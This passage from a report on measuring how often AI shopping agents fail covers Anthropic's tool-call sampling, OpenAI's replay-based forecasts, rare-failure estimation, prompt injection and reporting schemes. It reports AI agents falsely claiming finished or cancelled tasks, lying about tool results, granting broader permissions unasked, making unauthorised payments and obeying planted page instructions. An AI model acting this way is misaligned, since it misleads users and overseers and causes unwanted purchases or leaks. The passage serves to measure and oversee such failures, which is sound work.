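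They may also make the dispute figures less informative. A merchant who can produce the customer's signature will probably win more disputes, and customers who expect to lose may stop filing them. Chargebacks would then fall even if agents chose as badly as before.

American law may eventually require some of these records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user under documented, limited authority to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records, which is the evidence missing in the shirt dispute.

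### Do few reports mean few failures?

Incident lists contain hardly any failed purchases. An optimist could argue that we would have heard if agents often went badly wrong, since journalists would want to report on an agent that emptied somebody's bank account, angry customers can post screenshots, and security companies search for victims because victims help sell their products.

A lack of public cases is fairly good evidence that spectacular failures are rare, but weak evidence that ordinary ones are. Suppose agents complete a million purchases in a year, and let q be the chance that a certain kind of failure becomes a documented public case. If no case appears, the upper limit on the rate of that failure is about 3/(1,000,000 × q), by the rule of three.

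If an agent empties someone's bank account, the chance that the failure is reported, q, might be 20%. A year with a million purchases and no reports would then mean that this happened in fewer than about 15 of them. For an unwanted refurbished monitor, q might be 1 in 10,000. The upper limit would then be 3%, so agents could have bought as many as 30,000 unwanted monitors without a single documented case. Both values of q are guesses, but even if the second is ten times too low, as many as 3,000 unwanted monitors could have gone unreported.

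Agents also made few purchases until recently. In April 2026, Fortune described adoption of shopping agents as relatively limited. The 197-fold rise in agent orders on Forter's network came only that November. Most agent purchases are therefore very recent, and cardholders often have about 120 days to file a dispute. Some disputes over Black Friday 2026 won't be filed until spring 2027.

As orders grow, people will also be tempted to make the opposite mistake and take a rise in failures for a rise in the failure rate. If the number of purchases rises 197-fold while the failure rate halves, the number of failures still rises almost a hundredfold. Newspapers could therefore report many more failures even as the agents become safer.

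Surveys don't yet show how many failures the incident lists miss. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that some shoppers regretted following an AI's advice, which suggests there is more disappointment than the lists contain. But those shoppers were describing advice on orders they placed themselves, not orders an agent placed for them.

A lack of reports doesn't always mean that serious harm is rare either, if Mittal and colleagues' respondents were right that worse failures are harder to notice. An emptied account is obvious, but an agent that leaks a shopper's address and card details might cause a theft months later, and neither she nor her bank would have much reason to connect it to a product review the agent once read.

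## Estimating failure rates from usage logs and replayed sessions

A company that runs shopping agents can search its own logs for failures instead of waiting for complaints. It also knows how many tasks and purchases the agent completed, which gives it the denominator for a failure rate that incident lists lack. Outsiders can test the same agent, but they can't find out what its customers ask for or how often it fails them.

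A log of completed actions doesn't show what the shop delivered, and it also leaves out things the agent only claimed to do. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents that do office work, the most common failure was falsely claiming to have made a change, which happened in 290 of the 918 runs in which an agent broke the rules. If a shopping agent falsely tells a customer that it has cancelled her order, the order stays as it was. To catch this, the provider would have to compare the agent's messages with its actions.

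### Anthropic's count of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service other businesses use to build Claude into their products. A tool call is a single request by the model to use a tool, for example to run code, look something up or send an email. Claude then classified each call based on the surrounding text.

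About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a required approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring about how much damage agents could do in early 2026, but they don't measure how often agents failed, because an irreversible action can be what the user wanted, and an agent can buy the wrong monitor from a shop with free returns.

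The 0.8% is also a share of tool calls, not tasks. Suppose an agent makes 125 tool calls each time it books a non-refundable flight, and only the last call makes the payment. Then 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task includes an irreversible step. Anthropic couldn't reliably link the calls into sessions, so it couldn't calculate the share of tasks with such a step. Tasks that take more calls also carry more weight in the sample.

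Having Claude do the classifying adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, though they checked the method on internal data where possible. They found that Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when no one was, so they treat the figure for human involvement as an upper limit. On the other hand, some businesses may have had people review the agent's work where Anthropic couldn't see it.

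Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions had real consequences. One group of calls concerned cryptocurrency trades that agents made largely on their own, but the company couldn't determine whether those trades took place. It would have similar trouble with purchases, because an order to a mock shop can look like an order to a real one. E-commerce also made up a few per cent of the sampled calls at most, while software engineering made up nearly half.

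Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. If shoppers behave similarly, more purchases will go through without approval as customers get used to their agents. The rate of completed mistaken purchases could then rise even if the agent stays the same.

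Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A company with a shopping agent could search similar interruptions for near misses, but it couldn't count every interruption as one, because people interrupt for different reasons. Claude classified 32% of the interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

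### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has used its logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the old reply and everything after it.
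2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another AI model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, a shopper may have asked the old model whether a monitor has a certain port. In the replay, the new model answers her question, and the grader checks whether the answer refers to a search the model never made.

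The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including sexual content and lying about what a tool returned. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the actual rates, and made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

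### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's June announcement, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 agree with that median, and 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six kinds of misbehaviour that would also matter in a shopping agent.

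| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lies about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| States as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
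| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The rate of lies about tools tripled, as forecast. The worst of the 20 forecasts was for using the browser as a calculator. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

By the paper's figures, the median error would also have been about 1.5 times for someone who simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replays would beat this assumption, but their test did not support the prediction (p = 0.66, where 0.05 is the usual threshold). Replays came closer to the real rate than the assumption did in 8 of the 11 cases where that rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9.

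OpenAI's figure of 92% accuracy in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall also covers only changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays were right in 12 of 13 such cases, all involving disallowed content. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 67% to 99%. The replays were right on 8 of the 14 smaller changes, barely better than chance, for 20 of 27 overall. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a company shouldn't expect a new forecast to be right 92% of the time.

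The replays still predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which were right in only 7 of the same 13 cases. Those tests also use real messages, but OpenAI chose the messages because earlier models had handled them badly. Selecting conversations at random therefore probably explains much of the replays' advantage. Replays also give a model few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the usual safety tests.

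Many of the largest forecast errors should be fixable. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which separates errors caused by the replay setup from those caused by changes in what people asked. They concluded that with a perfect setup, its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. However, the same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so their agreement doesn't show that either is free of the grader's mistakes.

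These forecasts are the best evidence against the claim that controlled tests can't predict field rates. A replay is a controlled test, because researchers choose the model, the setting and the grader, and most of the forecasts were close to the rates they measured with that grader after release. But replays work because their tasks are a random sample of real use, unlike invented shopping tasks and attacks. OpenAI also could tell how far to trust the forecasts only by later measuring the rates in the field.

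### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chat because what it does next depends on what its tools return. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex.

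The model that simulated the tools could look at the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed an AI judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. This similarity supports the realism of the simulated tools, but replaying a model on its own sessions is an easier test than forecasting the behaviour of a new agent.

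According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 replayed internal coding tasks. OpenAI looked for actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, which is close to the standard of informed acceptance. Its monitor flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). The Wilson intervals are about 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra, without asking, gave the helper much broader permissions than it needed.

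These replays were somewhat less realistic. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as the real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning suggested it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the agent differently.

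### What a replay of purchases would need

A similar replay of purchases would need realistic shops. OpenAI could restore the code its employees had been working on, but an agent provider usually has only the shop pages that the old agent opened. The new agent may click on a monitor that the old one never opened. Suppose it tries to open 30 pages, and each has an independent 95% chance of being in the record. Only 21% of sessions would stay within the recorded pages (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). In the rest, another model would have to make up at least one page, including the price, the return terms and whether the monitor is refurbished, so the measured failure rate would depend partly on what that model made up. The new agent could read the live shop instead, but prices and stock would have changed. It would be better to save far more pages at the time of the original order, such as the page for every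 product in the search results.

The provider would also need to know what the shopper wanted. Replays work well for measuring how often an agent departs from the literal instruction, but it is harder to judge whether an informed shopper would have accepted the purchase. If a shopper returned the monitor that the old agent bought, the return doesn't show whether she would have kept the new agent's choice. The provider could ask a random sample of shoppers, preferably soon after the original order, whether they would have accepted what the new agent chose.

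A purchase also takes many steps, and a mistake in the first search can affect every later step. Williams and colleagues replayed only the model's next turn. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but this may not hold for a long shopping session with questions and approvals.

Replays are much more promising for estimating mis-purchases than injected actions, because recorded pages contain only the hostile text that criminals wrote for earlier agents. If a model generates pages missing from the recording, someone also has to decide how many should contain an attack, so the replay would assume the exposure rate it was supposed to help estimate.

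Even forecasts of mistaken purchases could quickly become outdated. Williams and colleagues warn that seasons, new products and new abilities all change what people ask for.

Outsiders could use this method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Estimates from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Using the WildChat replays, the researchers correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A public collection of shopping sessions could support similar estimates for purchases if it included the pages the agents read.

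### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Replays can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of failure must be more common than that to be detected, because somebody also has to recognise them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times. In a sample of 700,000, misbehaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour at least that common. For a known failure that never appeared in the sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its rate about seven times lower.

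*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get more information from a test with no failures by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows a certain behaviour when it answers that query. Two queries may both get a safe answer on the first try, even though one would go wrong once in 100 tries and the other once in a million. Researchers can tell them apart by running each query many times or, for short answers, by calculating the chance from the model's output probabilities.

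Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Using a standard result about the extreme values of large samples, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n:

−ln p(n) = k × n⁻ᶜ

They estimate the constants k and c from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then use the formula for much larger values of n.

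In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 shopping requests many times each and finds that p(100) is 0.1% and p(1,000) is 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so making n ten times larger multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, −ln p is about 3.1 for n = 10,000 and 2.0 for n = 100,000, which gives elicitation probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. The company should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 customer requests to go wrong about one time in eight.

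Jones and colleagues tested the method on AI-written queries that tried to get older Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one query among 90,000 would succeed. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the right answer, compared with 72% across all the test sizes and models they tried. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success if the truth were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But a company could still use such a forecast to decide which dangers to investigate before release.

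The method assumes that the test and real use draw queries from the same distribution. That may be roughly true of ordinary shopping requests if the company samples them from its logs. The assumption is poor for attacks, because criminals copy whatever works, so even the rarest query could become common. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

Applying this method to shopping agents would also take many sessions. Jones and colleagues usually calculated the chance of one specific short text, which takes a single pass through the model. A purchase can go wrong in many ways over dozens of steps, so a company would have to run each request repeatedly. In their smaller experiment with repeated sampling, they used at least 100 runs per query. At that rate, testing 900 requests would take 90,000 sessions, enough to try 90,000 different requests once each. Trying each request once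 would give a much better estimate of the overall failure rate, although repeated runs would be better for finding the most dangerous requests.

### Field rates that providers have published

No provider appears to have published the share of its agents' real purchases that were wrong or unauthorised. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's set of failure rates from real ChatGPT use. OpenAI defined the failures, the denominator and the period, which for GPT-5.4 was 12 to 26 March 2026. The grader found that about one reply in 390 falsely claimed to have finished a task, and about one in 480 lied about a tool. Similar lies from a shopping agent could lead a user to approve a bad order, but the rates can't be converted into failures per purchase because they come from chats, and a purchase may involve many replies or none that the user reads.

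OpenAI says it now monitors all tool use by outside customers' Astra agents for misaligned behaviour, so it could probably publish a closer estimate, but it doesn't seem to have released a rate from this monitoring. The system card does report unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces. Astra made them in 4.3% of tests when it had a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 6.8% without the policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 7.4% with the policy and 38.0% without it.

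These results suggest that clear rules about approval help, particularly for a more careless model. OpenAI deliberately gave Astra ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so one unauthorised payment in 23 tasks shouldn't be read as its rate in real use.

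## What companies would have to report

An agent's provider could publish a mis-purchase rate by counting the agent's completed purchases and asking a random sample of buyers whether they got what they wanted. The provider would need help from shops and banks to find out why purchases go wrong, and from outside testers to measure how the agent responds to attacks. Reporting systems already exist for aviation, self-driving cars and payment fraud, and the problems with those systems suggest how to design one for shopping agents.

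### Pilots' reports

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that it discussed only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the incident foreshadowed the TWA crash that killed 92 people that December. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so that people at other airlines can learn from them.

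The FAA, which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. This protects the people who report, because NASA removes their identities and destroys the original reports. The FAA also generally waives fines and licence suspensions for accidental violations reported within ten days. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts about problems such as unclear taxiway markings.

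These reports are good for finding causes but can't show how often something happens. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. The FAA advises against using the reports to find trends, partly because many people don't know about the system or don't bother to report. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database.

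NASA later tried to measure rates with a survey. It asked pilots how many safety problems they had seen and how many flights and hours they had flown, which gave it a denominator (National Academies, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*, 2009). The GAO, which audits the American government, found that the survey's design generally followed accepted principles but that the sample might not represent the pilots NASA wanted to study. An outside review concluded that nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends (Wood, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, 2009).

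One problem was that pilots had to remember and count past events. For one type of event, the National Academies found that 11 pilots accounted for 338 of the 350 reported cases, and one of them reported exactly 90. Many answers were round numbers, which is common when people can't recall the exact count. An auditor of shopping agents should therefore ask buyers about one recent order, with the receipt in front of them, rather than how many wrong purchases they have had this year.

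### Crash reports

Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving or driver-assistance system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. But companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company may therefore report more crashes than its rival only because it has more cars on the road.

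A company may also report more crashes because its cars transmit better data. Some makers of driver-assistance systems find out about a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA warns readers not to treat the reports as a representative sample.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tried to compare the most automated cars with human drivers. It excluded 25% of the unique records because nothing had crashed, a person was driving or the car wasn't on a public road. It then excluded 78% of the rest because they were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one record in six. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standard monthly mileage figures by location and for crash definitions closer to the ones police use. Studies of shopping agents could easily make a similarly uneven comparison if they counted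 every slightly disappointing agent order but counted people's own mistakes only when they returned something.

### Published fraud rates

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator publishes fraud rates for named firms. Its *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending a bank transfer. Metro Bank's customers lost £377 to these scams for every £1 million they sent, while AIB's customers lost £14. The regulator publishes rates by value and by number of payments, and a bank can rank very differently on the two measures. Of the 14 largest banking groups, Starling had the highest rate by number but the ninth highest by value.

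The PSR also measured firms that didn't send it any data. Only the 14 largest groups had to report, but they had to say which firms received the stolen money. From their records, the regulator worked out that almost 11% of the payments received by Guavapay, a small firm, were scams. Card networks and shops could similarly provide data on an agent provider that reports nothing about itself.

These figures have problems too. Banks disagreed about whether some cases counted as scams, such as those in which a victim moved money to her own account before losing it. The figures are also slow to appear. The February 2026 report covers payments made up to 7 October 2024, 16 months earlier. If a company updated its shopping agent every six weeks, a report that late would describe a version about eleven updates old.

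Publishing the rates may not have changed much by itself. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that the value of comparable scams fell by about 21% after October 2024, when firms had to start reimbursing most victims. Most firms said the published figures weren't a main reason for investing in fraud prevention, and Frontier's interviewees generally thought customers ignored the figures. The cost of reimbursing victims mattered much more to firms. The PSR planned to consult on the future of its performance data in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

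### A scheme for shopping agents

A workable scheme would combine regular counts from companies with outside checks:

| Part | Who would hold the data | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Marker on payments made by agents | Agent provider, merchant and card network | Disputes and returns per agent order |
| Tasks, attempted and completed purchases, their value, and users | Agent provider | The denominators |
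| Failures in shared categories | Provider, merchant and bank | Causes and severity |
| Random audits | Outside auditor | Mis-purchases per completed purchase |
| Random sample of pages agents read | Agent provider | Exposure to hostile text |
| Test purchases on live shops | Outside auditor | Differences between agents, and between agents and people |
| Harmless planted instructions | Participating shops | How often agents obey them |
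| Near misses | Provider, plus a neutral body for voluntary reports | Failures that somebody or something stopped |

The marker would identify the agent's provider and show whether the user approved that order. It is easy to add when the agent pays with its own token. If the agent uses an ordinary card number, its provider could report the order afterwards, using the order number on the shop's confirmation page.

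Companies would need common rules for counting. For example, if a shopper asks for a monitor and then changes the maximum price, that should count as one task. If she cancels the order a minute after the agent places it, it should still count as completed, with the cancellation noted.

The failure categories could follow the kinds described earlier. Companies should also be able to answer "unknown", as Kumar and colleagues allow in their registry of agent incidents. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. Depending on how those cases are settled, between 27% and 42% of the records of agents' actions involved real harm. Companies that settled such cases differently would report different rates for the same failures.

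### Asking buyers

The random audit matters most, because it finds failures that nobody reported. An outside auditor would draw orders at random from the provider's list. About a week after delivery, the auditor would show each buyer the details of the order and ask, in plain words, whether it meets the standard of informed acceptance and whether the agent had permission to place it.

The auditor should pay everyone who answers, so that less angry buyers answer too. To find overpayments, the auditor could compare a smaller sample of orders with prices saved from other shops when the orders were placed.

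A provider could cheat by leaving bad orders off its list, so the auditor should compare the list with marked payments at the card networks and with orders at a few large shops. A few thousand answers a month would be enough to measure a mis-purchase rate of about 1% fairly well.

The provider should report every figure by model version and by whether the user approved the order or the agent bought unattended. For example, an agent might complete 400,000 approved purchases in a month, with a mis-purchase rate of 1%, and 100,000 unattended purchases, with a rate of 2.5%. Its overall rate would be 1.3%. If half of its purchases were unattended a few months later, the overall rate would rise to 1.75%, even if the rate for each kind of purchase stayed the same.

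### Testing agents in real shops

Auditors could also test the agents with real purchases. They would open ordinary accounts, give each agent the same 500 mandates, let the orders go through and open the parcels. Some mandates should be impossible to meet, so that the right result is no purchase. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, 500 orders would cost about $109,000 per agent, though the auditors could return many of the goods. They could give the same mandates to human assistants to find out whether people do better.

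The provider must not be able to recognise the test accounts, or it could give them special treatment. Even if it can't, the test purchases wouldn't show how often agents fail in real use unless the auditors drew the mandates from real requests. They would still reveal merchant errors that can't be seen in a simulated shop and allow a fair comparison between agents from different companies.

Shops could plant harmless instructions on their own product pages, such as one asking AI agents to open a blank page. If the blank page had a different address for each visit, the shop could match each request to the agent that read the instruction. The shopper would lose only a fraction of a second.

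Agents may be more likely to follow an instruction to open a blank page than one to send somebody money, so a test that uses blank pages wouldn't measure how often they follow dangerous instructions. Auditors should test dangerous instructions only with their own accounts and a card with a low limit.

Providers would have to measure how often their agents encounter hostile text, since only they know which pages their agents read. Each month, a provider could draw a random sample of those pages, including ones behind a login, and have people check any text that seems to address an AI. Where hostile text is very rare, software could first flag suspicious pages for people to check, as it could for rare failures.

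Information about near misses would come from two sources. The provider would use its logs to count how often users cancelled an order at the approval step and how often a safeguard blocked a payment. Users, engineers and shop staff could also send confidential reports to a neutral body, as pilots do. These reports could include things the provider might never work out from its logs. For example, a shop employee might notice that agents stopped ordering refurbished monitors by mistake after the shop reworded a product page.

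### Joining records without names

The provider and the shop could join their records of an order by both running the order number through the same one-way scrambling formula, using a shared secret key. This would give them the same code. The shop could attach that code to the payment so that the bank could use it too.

Each company would then send the auditor a few facts under that code:

- from the provider: a monitor, at most $250, returns accepted, agent version 4.2, approved by the user
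- from the shop: $240, refurbished, delivered, not returned
- from the bank: no dispute

The auditor wouldn't need the buyer's name, address, card number or conversation. The provider could forward the auditor's questions to the buyer, and she could answer the auditor directly, so the provider wouldn't find out which customers had complained.

Even with names removed, somebody who knows that a neighbour bought an unusual telescope on a certain day might find her record. The auditor should keep price ranges and months instead of exact prices and dates, delete the codes after joining the records, and publish only totals for fairly large groups. NHTSA similarly publishes the month of each crash without the day and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number.

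### What the law requires now

Companies generally don't have to tell a regulator about an ordinary mis-purchase. As of December 2026, the main rules on AI incidents and payments either cover much more serious events or require fraud:

| Rule or programme | What it covers | Would the refurbished monitor count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to property | No |
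| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | AI incidents, reported voluntarily | Possibly, but nobody has to report it |
| Card networks' agent programmes | Identifying agents and securing payments | Only if the buyer disputes the payment |
| UK and EU payment-fraud statistics | Unauthorised payments and payments made because of fraud | No, unless the bank treats it as unauthorised |

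The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Shopping isn't on the law's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education and access to essential services. Most of the high-risk rules won't apply before 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

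The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the same high threshold applies. In November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law's July 2026 amendments put the EU's AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would include many shopping agents. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include fields for the number of completed tasks as well as the number of incidents, and makers of shopping agents could choose to use it.

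California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Agents would have to buy more than four million unwanted $240 monitors to cause that much damage, and the loss would also have to come from one of the dangers the law lists, such as a cyberattack.

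The OECD's 2025 framework is a standard form for describing an AI incident. Its definition of an incident includes harm to property, so a wasted $240 might qualify. But companies don't have to use the form. Each form describes one incident, so even a complete set wouldn't give a failure rate without a count of successful purchases.

Card networks are closer to having the right data. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a guide for banks, says payment systems still need, among other things, signed records of the customer's intent, proof of an agent's identity and new liability rules. It doesn't propose that anyone report how often agents fail. Visa already monitors merchants by comparing fraud reports and disputes with settled transactions, so it could calculate the same ratio for each agent provider if payments carried a marker identifying the provider. That ratio would still miss agent failures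 that nobody disputed.

Financial regulators also collect figures, but on other problems. UK and EU payment firms regularly report payments that customers didn't authorise or that criminals manipulated them into making. An injected payment is hard to classify, because the criminal manipulated the agent and not the customer. Regulation E requires American banks to investigate errors that customers report, but not to publish how many involved an agent. Britain's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to monitor whether their customers get good outcomes, which could include purchases by a bank's own agent, but it doesn't cover an AI company that provides no regulated financial service. Consumer protection law in Britain and the US forbids misleading claims about what an agent can do, but it doesn't require a company to measure its agent's mistakes.

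A company is more likely to have to report an injected action than a mis-purchase. If an agent obeyed instructions in a planted review and sent a European shopper's address to a stranger, the company responsible for her data might have to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Shopping records can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a surprise present, and some people won't want any auditor to have them, even without names. These people should be able to refuse the questions and keep their order out of the joined records, and the auditor should report how many did. But the provider and the bank already hold most of this information, and they can report the number of tasks and purchases without sharing anything about an individual.

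The cost of reporting is a reasonable worry for small firms. For comparison, NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that crash reporting takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. That is down from 31,319 hours, partly because NHTSA stopped asking several companies to report the same crash and requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Audits of agents' purchases would take more work. If each audit takes ten minutes, 2,000 a month would occupy about two people, which is a small expense for OpenAI or Meta but could be a large one for a start-up.

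Exempting small firms would be a mistake, though. In the UK figures, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 10% of consumers' payments by number but 48% of the scam payments. Small agent providers could report only basic counts, and a shared auditor could check a sample of orders from many of them. This would give a rate for small providers as a group, and the auditor could look more closely at any firm with unusually many disputes.

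Some companies would also look worse because they search harder for failures. Suppose random audits estimate that one provider makes about 1,000 mis-purchases and a rival of the same size makes about 2,000. If the first finds 900 of its mistakes (90%) in its logs and the rival finds only 100 (5%), the first would report nine times as many failures despite making half as many. Regulators should therefore rank companies by audited rates, if they rank them at all, and publish the share of failures that each company had already found, so that companies have a reason to look for their mistakes.

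Providers and their staff may still hide problems if every report can lead to a fine. Near-miss reports should therefore be voluntary and carry some protection from penalties, as in aviation. The counts and audits should be mandatory, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to opt out.

Published results could help attackers, particularly if they show which agent most often obeys planted instructions. But an attacker can already test a public agent for the price of a subscription, so he probably wouldn't learn much from a yearly compliance rate. The exact wording of a successful injection or the kind of page where it works would be much more useful to him. The auditor should send those details privately to the provider and to others with the same weakness, and publish them only after the companies have had time to fix it.
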